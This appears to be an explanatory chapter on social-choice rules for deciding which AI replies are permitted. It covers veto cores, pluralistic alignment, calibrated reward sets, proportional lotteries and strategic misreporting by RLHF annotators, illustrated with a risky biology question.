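Ruling out an option before any vote or lottery is itself a collective decision, and people who disagree about risk will disagree about that too. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues call this decision *collective consent* in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), a paper from the ASPAI project. They look for rules that return a set of permitted options instead of a winner. The set may contain all, some or none of the options, and a later procedure chooses among those that remain. A medical review board sets limits in this way when it decides which treatments doctors may give, as does a grid operator who decides which actions an automated controller may take without human approval.

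In this model, each person reports a utility for every option and a threshold, and approves every option whose utility reaches the threshold. The rules described below use only each person's ranking of the options and which options they approve, so they never compare utilities between people.

If everyone approves any reply to the risky biology question that they rate at 0.3 or more on their own scale, each group approves its top two of the three replies and rejects its last. The full answer (F) then gets 65 approvals, general guidance (G) gets 75, and the refusal (R) gets 60.

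Dong and colleagues give three reasons for withholding consent from an option: too few people approve it, permitting it would disproportionately burden a minority, or a decisively better option is available.

### Too little support

The rule for the first ground is an *approval threshold*, which permits every option that at least a share α of the people approve. All three replies pass when α is 50 per cent, but only guidance passes when it is 70 per cent. The right level depends on the use and isn't set by the theory.

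Dong and colleagues prove that approval thresholds are the only rules with four properties:

- whether an option passes depends only on what people report about that option;
- it doesn't matter who reports what;
- two options that everyone rates equally get the same verdict;
- an extra approval never hurts an option.

A rule with these properties can use only the number of approvals each option receives, and it must apply the same threshold to every option. The proof allows one odd case, in which the threshold is so high that no option ever passes.

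This rule's independence makes it easy to explain but also limits it. If 40 people reject a reply, the count is the same whether they each find it slightly worse than they would like, for different reasons, or all consider it the worst thing the system could do.

### A veto in proportion to size

Voting theorists have long studied how to protect groups of the second kind. In 1978 Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure in which each voter suggests one option, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out the option they like least. Nobody ends up with their worst outcome, but the result can depend on who goes first. Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, gave the veto to groups instead of individuals, proposing that x per cent of the people should be able to exclude x per cent of the options.

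In exact terms, suppose there are n people and m options, and a coalition of s people objects to option c. Let B be the set of options that every member of the coalition prefers to c. The coalition blocks c if

|B| / m > 1 − s/n

The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that no coalition blocks. A coalition blocks an option when its members all prefer enough of the same alternatives to it. The number required falls as the coalition grows, from nearly all the alternatives for a small group to only a few for a large one.

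In the earlier example, 60 people rank three replies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. The 40 can block A because they prefer two-thirds of the list to it, and they need only more than 60 per cent. Everyone prefers B to C, so the whole population blocks C. That leaves B, which is also Borda's choice, whereas the maximal lottery picks A. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) uses the same numbers to argue that neither answer is right in every setting. A president whom 60 per cent of the public would rather not have will struggle to govern, which favours A. But a settlement of an armed dispute that gives 40 per cent their worst outcome is unlikely to stop the fighting, which favours B.

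The core always contains at least one option. To prove this, we can have all voters strike out options at the same speed, each working up from the bottom of what remains in their own ranking, until the list is empty. We call the option that lasts longest c. While c remains, the members of any coalition strike only options they like no better than c, so they never strike any in B. Together they strike a share s/n of the list, all of it outside B, so B makes up at most 1 − s/n of the list, which is too little to block c. Ianovski and Kondratev turned this argument into a voting rule, veto by consumption, which selects from the core and doesn't depend on the order of the voters. They also report Moulin's result that no other way of giving equal-sized groups equal veto power produces a smaller set that is never empty.

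*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to elections with several winners, and *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends it to rules that return a whole ranking.

### Only objectors may block

Moulin's core uses only rankings, so a coalition can block an option that all its members would accept, just because they prefer other options. Dong and colleagues' *disapproval veto core*, which this section also calls the basic veto core, adds the condition that a coalition can block an option only if every member rejects it.

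For the biology question, the 35 prefer two-thirds of the list to the full answer. They need more than 65 per cent to block it, so they narrowly succeed. The 40 block the refusal in the same way. The 25 reject guidance but would need to prefer more than 75 per cent of the list to it, so they cannot block it, and guidance is the only permitted reply. With three options, a group must contain more than a third of the people to exclude even the reply that all its members rank last.

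Dong and colleagues also want every exclusion to be traceable to somebody. They require a *witness function*, which lists the coalitions responsible for excluding each option and lists none exactly when the option is permitted. They then ask for four properties:

- if a minority and a majority rank the options in opposite orders and the minority rejects everything, the minority can block its worst options up to its share of the population;
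- whether a coalition blocks an option depends only on its own members' reports;
- a coalition that blocks an option still does so if a member comes to prefer more options to it;
- a coalition that blocks an option still does so if a member starts to approve more of the other options.

Any rule with these properties must exclude everything that the disapproval veto core excludes. The proof starts from an artificial population in which the coalition S and everyone else are exact opposites, so the first property lets S block c. It then replaces the members' rankings with their real ones, which never shrinks the set of options a member prefers to c, and adds their real approvals. Finally, it replaces the outsiders' reports with their real ones, which can't matter because of the second property. S remains on the list of responsible coalitions throughout.

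The theorem shows that the disapproval veto core is the most permissive rule that protects minorities in this way. It doesn't show that the core is the best rule, because a rule that excludes every option and blames every coalition also has the four properties.

Its permissiveness is also a weakness, because it can permit an option that nobody approves. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, give an example with options a, b, c and d. One voter approves b and c, another b and d, and the last c and d. Each voter ranks the two approved options first, then a, and then the remaining option. Each can block their lowest-ranked option, which eliminates b, c and d and leaves a, although no one approves a and two of the three voters approve each of the others. Letting voters block only options they don't approve doesn't help, because none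 of them approves the option they block. The paper's own remedy drops rankings and gives more influence to voters who approve many options. In this example, it guarantees that at least one of any two voters approves the winner, which rules out only a.

### Weighting the veto by approval

Another way to picture the veto is to give each person 1/n units of veto power, with each excluded option using up 1/m. A coalition blocks c if its members together have more than enough veto power to exclude c and every other option that at least one of them likes no better than c.

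Increasing the budgets makes it harder for an unpopular option to survive. If everyone has twice as much to spend, any majority that rejects an option can exclude it. But this also doubles the power of every small group. The *approval-weighted veto core* avoids that by setting a separate budget for each option. If a(c) people approve c, each objector has 1/a(c) to spend instead of 1/n. A coalition of s objectors then blocks c if

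|B| / m > 1 − s/a(c)

An option that nobody approves is excluded automatically.

Suppose ten people consider ten options, and three of them reject an option that the other seven approve. In the basic veto core, the three need to prefer more than 1 − 3/10 of the list to it, so they must agree on eight better options. In the weighted version they need more than 1 − 3/7, or about 57 per cent, so six are enough. The table gives the number of better options that all the objectors have to agree on, if everybody else approves:

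| Objectors out of ten | Basic veto core | Doubled budgets | Approval-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot block | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted version stays fairly close to the basic one for small groups and meets the doubled version as the objectors approach a majority.

The general measure of this is *veto power*, the share of the options that a coalition of a given size can exclude whatever the others report. Suppose a coalition of s people rejects every option and its members all put the same share t of the list at the bottom of their rankings. They all prefer at least 1 − t of the list to any option in that bottom part, so they block the option if t < s/a(c). Their power is weakest when everybody else approves the option, which makes a(c) equal to n − s. They can therefore always exclude any share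 of the list below s/(n − s). They can't guarantee more, because if the others approve everything, the coalition's whole budget is s/(n − s), and they will fail to block some option in any larger bottom part.

For three people out of ten, this limit is 3/7, or about 43 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the basic version. The share of options they exclude must be strictly below the limit, so they can be sure of excluding four options out of ten instead of two.

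The majority threshold follows from the condition. If more than half the people reject c, they outnumber those who approve it, so s/a(c) is greater than 1. This makes the right-hand side of the condition negative, so the objectors block c even if they agree on nothing else.

The weighted rule also ensures that a new objector can never bring a blocked option back, which can happen under the basic rule because it counts everybody in the denominator. In the ten-person case, suppose the three objectors agree on eight better options, so the basic rule excludes the option. Five more people then join who also reject it, but each ranks it fifth. The original three are now only a fifth of the population and would need to agree on more than eight better options to block it. No larger coalition can block it either, because its members would agree on at most four better options. The basic rule therefore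 permits the option when eight of fifteen people reject it, although it excluded the option when only three of ten did.

Moulin showed that any rule that protects coalitions with a veto power above s/n will sometimes rule out every option. In the example from Halpern and colleagues, the weighted rule excludes all four options. For the biology question, it only just permits guidance. The ratio of the 25 objectors to the 75 supporters is 1/3, and to block guidance it would have to exceed the share of the list that the objectors don't prefer to guidance, which is also 1/3. If one of the 40 joined the objectors, no reply would be left.

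### When something decisively better exists

An option can have broad support and offend no sizeable minority, yet be hard to defend because another option is plainly better. Dong and colleagues consider unanimous approval the clearest case. They see no reason to permit an option that someone rejects if everyone approves another.

Their rule for this ground compares options in pairs, adjusting for approval. Write n(c, d) for the number of people who either approve c and reject d, or reject both but prefer c. A person's preference between two options they approve doesn't count. Option c does at least as well as d if n(c, d) ≥ n(d, c). The *disapproval Smith set* contains every option that can reach all the others through a chain in which each option does at least as well as the next. Chains are needed because these comparisons, like ordinary majorities, can form a cycle, and every option in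 a cycle can reach the others in it.

The biology replies no longer form a cycle. Guidance beats the full answer by 35 to 25, because 35 people approve guidance and reject the full answer, while 25 do the opposite. Guidance also beats the refusal by 40 to 25, and the full answer beats the refusal by 40 to 35. The set therefore contains only guidance. The original cycle depended on people's preferences between two replies when they could accept either one.

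An option that everyone approves beats any option that someone rejects and ties with other unanimously approved options. When unanimously approved options exist, the disapproval Smith set therefore contains exactly those. On its own, this set gives no veto to groups smaller than half the population, and it can permit an option that most people reject. Dong and colleagues therefore first apply the approval-weighted veto core and then take the disapproval Smith set of what remains. The combination keeps the veto power of s/(n − s), the majority threshold and the priority for unanimously approved options. The first step can't remove unanimously approved options, because only people who object to an option may block it.

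Giving unanimous options priority makes sense if the system needs only one answer, but it is harder to justify if the aim is a set of acceptable behaviours. One bland reply that all 100 people can tolerate would rule out a much more helpful one that 99 approve. Dong and colleagues suggest a less strict alternative for real elections, the disapproval Pareto set, which drops an option only when a single other option dominates it. But a unanimously approved option dominates everything that anyone rejects, so the bland reply would still rule out the more helpful one.

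### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on OpenAI's CoVal dataset and four other collections. For CoVal, about 1,000 annotators from 19 countries each read up to 20 value-laden prompts and ranked four AI replies to each (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). One prompt comes from a manager who asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. To get replies that differed, the researchers had a model write from several points of view. Annotators could also flag replies as unacceptable. Dong and colleagues treated a flag as a rejection and the absence of one as approval. After they excluded prompts on which nobody rejected a reply, 319 cases remained.

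The kidney data use 301 people's views on who should receive a transplant. The Moral Machine data treat 137 countries as voters on how self-driving cars should behave, using preferences that a model learned from choices between accidents. Both datasets use 100 randomly generated profiles as the options. The remaining data come from nine political election surveys and 600 simulated elections.

| Dataset | Cases | Basic veto core permits an option without majority approval | Majority threshold permits an option that a minority could block |
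|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Simulated | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The two simplest rules fail in opposite ways, each in about 16 per cent of the CoVal cases. In the political surveys, the least popular option that the basic veto core permitted typically had only 4 per cent approval. Averaging utilities does not solve the problem either, since a rule that permits every option whose average utility reaches the average threshold failed minority protection in 12 CoVal cases and 27 of the 60 kidney cases.

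The theorems guarantee that the approval-weighted veto core has no failures of either kind, so finding none was not a test of it. The share of options it permits is more informative. In simulated elections with between 5 and 50 options, it permitted somewhat under a third of them, while the basic version permitted more than half. Adding the disapproval Smith set cut the share to about 3.5 per cent when there were 50 options. In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one reply had unanimous approval. The weighted core also permitted a reply that someone had rejected in 132 of these cases, while the combined rule did so in none.

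With only four replies, as in CoVal, a group of no more than half the annotators can block a reply only if it makes up more than a quarter of the total and all its members rank the reply last. In 50 cases, then, over a quarter of the annotators rejected a reply and ranked it last, although at least half approved it. Some of these conflicts could be accidents of who was on the panel, because the panels are small. With 17 annotators, roughly the average for the dataset, five are enough to block a reply. If a fifth of the wider population would reject a reply and rank it last, a random panel of 17 would contain at least five such people about 24 per cent of the time.

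The approval data are also imprecise. Flagging was optional, so an annotator who skipped it counts as approving everything. Some annotators flagged a reply they had ranked above an unflagged one, so the researchers had to adjust the rankings. Many voters in the political surveys named only their favourites, so it is largely unclear what they would find intolerable. Dong and colleagues recommend asking people directly which options they like least if the purpose is to protect minorities.

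### Who writes the list?

A veto over a share of the options depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the developer adds rewordings of the refusal to the biology replies, and everyone regards them as equal to the original:

| Replies on the list | Basic veto core permits | Approval-weighted core permits |
|---|---|---|
| F, G and R | G | G |
| One extra copy of R | G and both versions of R | Nothing |
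| Two extra copies of R | All three versions of R | Nothing |

The copies take up more of the bottom of the 40's rankings, so in the basic version the 40 can no longer exclude every refusal. They also add to the options that the 25 prefer to guidance, so the 25 can now block it. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore shift veto power without changing anyone's preferences or votes.

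Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, see a benefit in counting copies of an option separately. They study how to choose one statement that a divided group can share, and they replace the list of options with a probability distribution over everything a language model might write. A model might produce a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and an insult to a minority 1 per cent of the time, and a slight majority might prefer the insult. A voting rule that treats the neutral summaries as copies of one option would then let the insult win. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1 per cent of the people can block the insult if its members prefer all the neutral summaries.

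This argument works only if the distribution of statements the model generates is a fair measure of what is normal. Chooi and colleagues accept that people would have to find this distribution broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model without further training, one tuned for the purpose, or one that answers as randomly chosen members of the population. Small differences in the distribution can change the result. If half the people prefer one statement and half prefer another, the core contains only the statement the model generates slightly more often.

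Chooi and colleagues also show how to find a suitable statement without ranking every possible one. The method samples many statements, then repeatedly picks a random person and removes the statement that person likes least, until one remains. The number of samples depends on the error allowed, not on the size of the population. But to come within 10 percentage points of the exact veto condition with 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many questions, most of which involve picking the worst of thousands of statements. People couldn't answer these, so a model would have to predict the answers. Chooi and colleagues tested the method on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people.

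When options vary continuously, Dong and colleagues measure the size of a set of options by its volume, as Alamdari and colleagues did for policies. Using volume avoids counting paraphrases as separate options, but someone must still choose how to scale each dimension, because stretching one gives more weight to differences along it.

### Useful options can go too

All the guarantees assume that people report honestly, and Dong and colleagues leave incentives to future work. Three people out of ten who mildly dislike an option have an incentive to rank it last and mark it unacceptable. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if a voter can improve the worst option left in Moulin's core by submitting a false ranking, a computer can find such a ranking quickly.

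Honest vetoes also cause trouble, because the rules depend on how large the objecting group is and how many options it agrees are better, not on whether the option would harm anyone. In the biology example, the 35 exclude the full answer because they fear misuse, and the 40 exclude the refusal because they want information. The same condition lets a united minority block accurate advice about contraception or vaccines. It can also let a dangerous reply through. If 20 people out of 100 have good evidence that a reply would help someone build a weapon, they can't block it in the basic version unless they prefer more than 80 per cent of the list to it.

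An empty list is another problem for a system that has to respond. Dong and colleagues allow the rule to return nothing, which makes sense for a controller that can hand over to a person. A chatbot usually refuses instead, but refusing is one of the options, and in this example 40 people rejected it. The developer needs to agree on a fallback beforehand, or whoever prefers the default will get their way when the list is empty.

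Because the witness function identifies the coalition, a developer can ask its members what harm they expect before making an exclusion final, and have others check any factual claims they make. If the 35 fear one hazardous step in the full answer, removing that step may produce a fourth reply that they would approve. On a small panel, naming a coalition may reveal how individuals voted, so the developer should tell panellists in advance who will see the names.

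## Keeping several answers instead of one

After ruling out the unacceptable options, a developer may still have several left and doesn't always have to pick one for everybody. Thoughtful people disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat or how much religion belongs in a funeral, and a chatbot can give them different answers without anyone losing out. The developer has less reason to preserve a disagreement that better information would end, such as when half the annotators have missed a wrong dosage or imagine a different person asking the question than the other half does.

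### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues distinguish three ways for a system to reflect a range of views:

| Kind | What the system does | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Whether it leaves out a reasonable answer or includes an unreasonable one |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | Whether the answer is faithful to that perspective |
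| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Whether the frequencies match |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Suppose 70 per cent of a population think eating meat is acceptable and 30 per cent think it is wrong. An Overton system explains both views every time, a steerable one argues the vegetarian case on request, and a distributional one calls eating meat acceptable in 70 per cent of its replies. A model could succeed at one of these and fail at another, for example by matching the 70–30 split but arguing the vegetarian case badly.

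If a model presents all the reasonable answers, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and setting a fringe view beside a well-supported one creates a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model state how much support each view has. Steering a model by broad labels such as nationality can produce stereotypes. A model that matches a population's mix of views will repeat the most common ones most often, even when they are harmful.

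The developer also has to decide whose views to use as the standard. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall 50–50 split. They found 29 works that specified both a kind of pluralism and a real population to compare with. Only four of these covered Overton pluralism, and none of the four examined a particular country or subgroup. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their outputs.

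### A small set of reward functions

Strong training on a single reward model tends to leave only a few high-scoring replies. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace it with a small set of reward functions, each with a weight, and train a separate policy on each. For any two replies, every function votes for the one it scores higher. The set is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if

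average of (weighted share of functions that prefer A − share of people who prefer A)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of replies from the base model.

For the risky biology question, three functions can reproduce the groups' rankings of the full answer (F), the general guidance (G) and the refusal (R), with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Functions with a combined weight of 0.65 then rank F above G, 0.75 rank G above R, and 0.60 rank R above F. These totals match the observed win rates exactly, so the error is 0. A single function ranks the replies in one order and predicts that the higher reply in each pair always wins. The best order is F, G, R, with an error of 0.18. Converting Bradley–Terry scores to probabilities reduces the error to about 0.03, but every pair is still off by about 17 percentage points because no set of scores can represent the cycle.

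The method doesn't require a record of which annotator gave which answer, but it needs several annotators per pair. Unlike distributional preference learning, it keeps together the scores that belong to one outlook, though that outlook may not be one that anyone holds. With only two functions, the best fit to the biology example gives 60 per cent of the weight to the ranking F, G, R and 40 per cent to R, G, F, and none of the 100 people holds the second ranking.

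A sampling argument shows why a small set can be enough. If we pick k people at random and give their reward functions equal weight, the expected squared error on a pair of answers A and B is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the population that prefers A to B. This is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or about 10 percentage points per pair, however large the population is. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of at most ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. But they prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set from the win rates is NP-hard, even for a single prompt.

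In practice, the method trains the functions one at a time. It trains each new function on the gaps between people's votes and those of the existing set, then readjusts all the weights. In tests on four datasets with Llama-3-8B, a small language model, two to four functions had a lower error on new prompts than any single function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six. The comparison is lenient because the single function must cast its whole vote for one reply. Bradley–Terry probabilities would be harder to beat, as the biology example suggests.

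Another theorem lets the developer remove functions that disagree with people unusually often, though this makes calibration somewhat worse. Removing them offers little protection when opinion is divided. In the biology example, even the best single ranking disagrees with a random person on 40 per cent of pairs, so no ranking disagrees often enough to count as an outlier. The method can also remove harmless functions because they are unusual and keep harmful ones because they are common.

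Once trained, the policies can support any of the three kinds of pluralism. The system can show a reply from each policy, use the policy that best matches the user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

### Probability in proportion to support

If each policy gives its favourite biology reply, a random draw produces F 40 per cent of the time, G 35 per cent and R 25 per cent. This is the same as choosing a person at random and using their favourite, a rule that social choice theorists call *random dictatorship*. Maximal lotteries, by contrast, do not assign probabilities in proportion to support.

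*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns proportional representation into an axiom that requires each reply's probability to be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, so α = 1 means perfect proportionality. These shares can't always be calculated from pairwise win rates, but a reply's share can't exceed its lowest win rate, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it to every rival. Kim and colleagues give each reply a probability proportional to that lowest win rate.

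In the biology example, F's worst win rate is 40 per cent (against R), G's is 35 per cent (against F), and R's is 25 per cent (against G). These upper limits on the true shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, so each must equal the true share, and the rule recovers all three.

Other profiles are harder to reconstruct. If 50 people rank the replies F, G, R and 50 rank them R, G, F, every pair splits evenly and the rule gives each reply a third. F and R then get two-thirds of their fair share, and G gets a third although nobody ranks it first. In general, α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the worst win rates, and a developer can calculate this bound from the data. No method that uses only win rates can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of options.

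The rule also satisfies unanimity and, unlike maximal lotteries, monotonicity. A group with a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. For the group of 25, which is a quarter of the population, that general limit is 62.5 per cent.

Always choosing a reply that beats every other by a majority conflicts with proportionality, because the minority's favourite then gets no probability. Kim and colleagues let developers compromise between the two by multiplying each reply's probability by exp(b × its lowest win rate against any other reply), then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Setting b to 10 changes the probabilities in the biology lottery to about 60, 32 and 8 per cent. As b grows, the rule approaches a method that always picks the majority winner when there is one.

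In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the rule with b set to 0 had an α of 0.49, and the film it chose beat a random one 60 per cent of the time. The films chosen by RLHF and Nash learning won 78 and 77 per cent of the time, but α was 0 for both methods because they never chose some groups' favourites. In tests of a language model with two kinds of simulated user groups, the rule raised α from DPO's 0.38 to 0.50 for one kind and from 0.13 to 0.14 for the other. These results are modest evidence that the rule works for open-ended text, and they depend on another model's judgement of which group each reply suited.

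The axiom considers only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second is not guaranteed any probability, even if most people would prefer it to a random draw between two extremes. Proportionality therefore suits a single important decision less well than repeated choices such as recommendations, where each group gets its turn.

### A few statements for a whole population

Proportional representation can also apply to a written summary of people's opinions. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz et al., 2023) uses a language model to write k statements that together represent n people. The process looks for a statement that n/k people would rate as highly as possible, assigns it to the n/k people who like it most, and repeats with the people who remain.

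The guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. If a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement θ or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate θ or higher. This holds because the whole group is still available in the round when the process first sets aside one of its members. The best statement in that round must therefore have at least n/k available people who rate it θ or higher. The process sets aside the n/k people who like it most, so that member must rate it at least θ.

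The proof assumes that the model writes the best possible statement each time and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. In a pilot on abortion policy, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. The researchers used 100 US residents' answers to write five statements, then asked 100 other residents to rate them. They assigned each statement to 20 of these raters to maximize the average rating.

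Of the 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements from the same answers without the formal process, the figure was 78, so the process added only a little to what the model could do alone. The test for unfairly ignored groups showed a larger difference. With the other set's statements as alternatives, the largest group with a complaint had five members under the formal process and nine under the simple prompt, both below the 20 required for a violation.

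*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to imperfect models and limits the total length of the text. If predicted ratings may be off by one point and generated statements get at least 80 per cent of the possible support, a group needs to be 25 per cent larger to have a claim, and its members may be up to two points worse off. The length limit matters because giving each view equal space can mislead readers about how much support it has. When nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, the paper's rule gives the majority view 90 per cent of the text. On drug reviews and a city's public consultation, the paper's system had the highest average rating of five methods, but GPT-4o supplied the ratings.

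A set of statements can show a developer what the public thinks without determining what the system should do. Boehmer and colleagues describe an earlier pilot of the method, in which members of the US public gave their views on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

### An answer for each user

Personalisation goes further than a small set of policies by modelling each user with a separate reward function. Few users give enough feedback to train one from scratch. According to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, developers instead learn a few reward components that all users share and estimate each person's weights on them from a handful of choices.

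Tailoring answers to each user can help without raising deep questions about values, as when one user wants short answers and another wants worked examples. It also lets people with minority tastes get what they want even when they would be outvoted. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system can predict each user well without representing the population. Such a system may also keep showing people what they already believe.

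Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward functions small partly to avoid echo chambers. A small set prevents extreme tailoring, but someone who always chooses the same policy will still hear only one outlook. To show that person other views, the system has to include them in its answers, at least on contested public questions.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard for such answers. As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on every side. People don't have to agree with the answer as a whole. Stray rejects the alternative of training a system never to change anyone's political views, because such a system would have to hide good arguments or even lie.

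Requiring equal percentages can favour an answer that both sides approve of less. Suppose 80 per cent of one side and 60 per cent of the other approve of one answer, while 50 per cent of each side approve of another. The definition favours the second answer. Choosing the answer with the highest approval on its less satisfied side would avoid this.

### When one person's answer affects others

All these methods work best when each user bears most of the consequences of the answer they get. They work less well for the risky biology question, because the 35 people who most fear the full answer are worried about what others will do with it.

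None of the three kinds of pluralism addresses that fear. An Overton system includes the full answer among the reasonable ones, so everybody gets it. A steerable system gives it to anyone who asks from the right perspective. A distributional system gives it 40 per cent of the time, so users can get it by asking again, as with a maximal lottery. If one copy is enough to cause harm, all three systems effectively release the information.

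Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, observe that nobody benefits when AI helps malicious actors, because the harm falls on everyone. People who disagree about releasing an AI system that could do this therefore need to decide jointly, through a shared risk limit, a vote or a veto. Sorensen and colleagues' approach is compatible with such decisions because it allows safety restrictions on what counts as a reasonable answer and advocates customisation only within an acceptable range.

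If any effect on others were enough to require a single collective answer, little pluralism would remain, because almost every answer affects other people. Advice about vaccines changes who catches a disease, and political arguments change elections. The case for a collective answer is stronger when the harm is severe, hard to reverse and shown by evidence that others can check, and disliking what a stranger reads is not enough to justify one. The decision also has to count the harm of refusing to answer, since a researcher who is refused may have patients whom the answer would have helped.

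A joint decision can still treat people differently. It might give verified laboratories the full answer and everyone else general guidance, because the risk differs between them. Unlike with steering, users can't qualify for the full answer just by stating a preference.

Even with the full answer removed, the group has to choose between guidance and refusal rather than leave that choice to each user, because the 25 oppose guidance over what other people might do with it. If the group chooses guidance, users can still choose its length, tone and technical level. When someone asks whether such information should be public, the system can explain all three groups' reasons without including the hazardous detail.

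## Guarding against strategic answers

When a group has to settle on one reply, some people may do better by misreporting what they want. In the biology example, the 25 rank the refusal (R) first, the full answer (F) second and general guidance (G) last. Borda's rule, which ranks replies by average win rate, gives them G if everyone is honest. Suppose they all report F, R, G instead:

| Reports | F | G | R | Winner |
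|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 | G |
| The 25 report F, R, G | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 | F |

F now wins, and the 25 prefer it to G. Six of them could have changed the result, because each one who moves F above R adds 0.005 to F's score, and F starts 0.025 behind. The 35 who most fear the full answer can't stop this, since they already rank G first and F last. On the original 0-to-1 scale, the lie raises utility from 0 to 0.3 for each of the 25 but lowers it from 1 to 0 for each of the 35, and average utility falls from 0.59 to 0.475.

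Maximal lotteries can also be manipulated, in this case by the 35. If they report R, G, F instead of G, R, F, refusal beats both other replies by 60 to 40 and the lottery always picks it. They value that outcome at 0.8, compared with 0.44 for the lottery that results from honest reports.

### Two theorems about honest voting

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it picks a single winner from everyone's rankings, accepts every combination of rankings, and has at least three possible winners. In a dictatorship, one person's first choice among the possible winners always wins.

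The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, and majority voting is then strategyproof. For any rule it covers, the theorem guarantees only that some combination of preferences gives somebody a reason to lie, not that manipulation is common or easy.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that return a lottery. Such a rule is strategyproof if nobody can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities lie behind it. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind amounts to drawing at random from a fixed list of simpler rules, each of which either responds to only one person's ranking or can only choose between two particular options. If there are at least three options and the rule must pick any option that everyone ranks first, it has to be a random dictatorship, which draws one person with fixed probabilities and picks their top choice.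 Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only when its owner is drawn. In the biology example, giving everyone an equal chance of being drawn gives an average utility of 0.53, about 10 per cent less than guidance.

### From ballots to labels

Annotators usually choose between two answers rather than submit rankings, but the same lie still works. The 25 only need to mark F as better than R whenever they compare the two, and can answer honestly otherwise. With an even base model and β at 10, training on these labels raises full answers from about 33 to 94 per cent of replies. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with pointing out that the Borda count implicit in RLHF can give annotators a reason to misreport.

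Halpern and colleagues stress that a label, unlike a vote in a single election, can affect replies the annotator never saw, because the reward model has to generalise. Someone who always marks down replies that mention a particular drug could therefore lower the scores of such replies to questions nobody has asked yet. An annotator's influence also depends on how many people judge the same pair. Someone who supplies the only label decides that comparison alone, but one label among hundreds hardly matters.

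However, annotators seldom know how others will answer or which pairs they will see. For the 25, lying makes sense only if they know that refusal has no chance of winning.

### What one dishonest annotator can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the linear model described earlier, in which an annotator's utility for a reply is a weighted sum of its features. Each annotator compares a fixed set of pairs and can lie by answering as if they had different weights. The developer estimates everyone's weights and chooses the policy with the highest total utility.

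Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about clarity, both with a weight of 1. Reply A has 0.5 of each feature, and reply B has 0.75 of detail and no clarity. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total utility of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the annotator who wants detail falsely reports a weight of -1 on clarity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises that annotator's true utility from 0.5 to 0.75. With a slightly different second annotator, the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group.

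In another construction, a single annotator does much more damage by falsely claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The winning reply is then one that has a great deal of this feature, which the liar slightly prefers but which is worthless to everyone else. Total utility falls from almost its maximum to almost zero. The construction only works if the honest annotators' preferences are so weak that one exaggerated report counts for as much as all of theirs combined.

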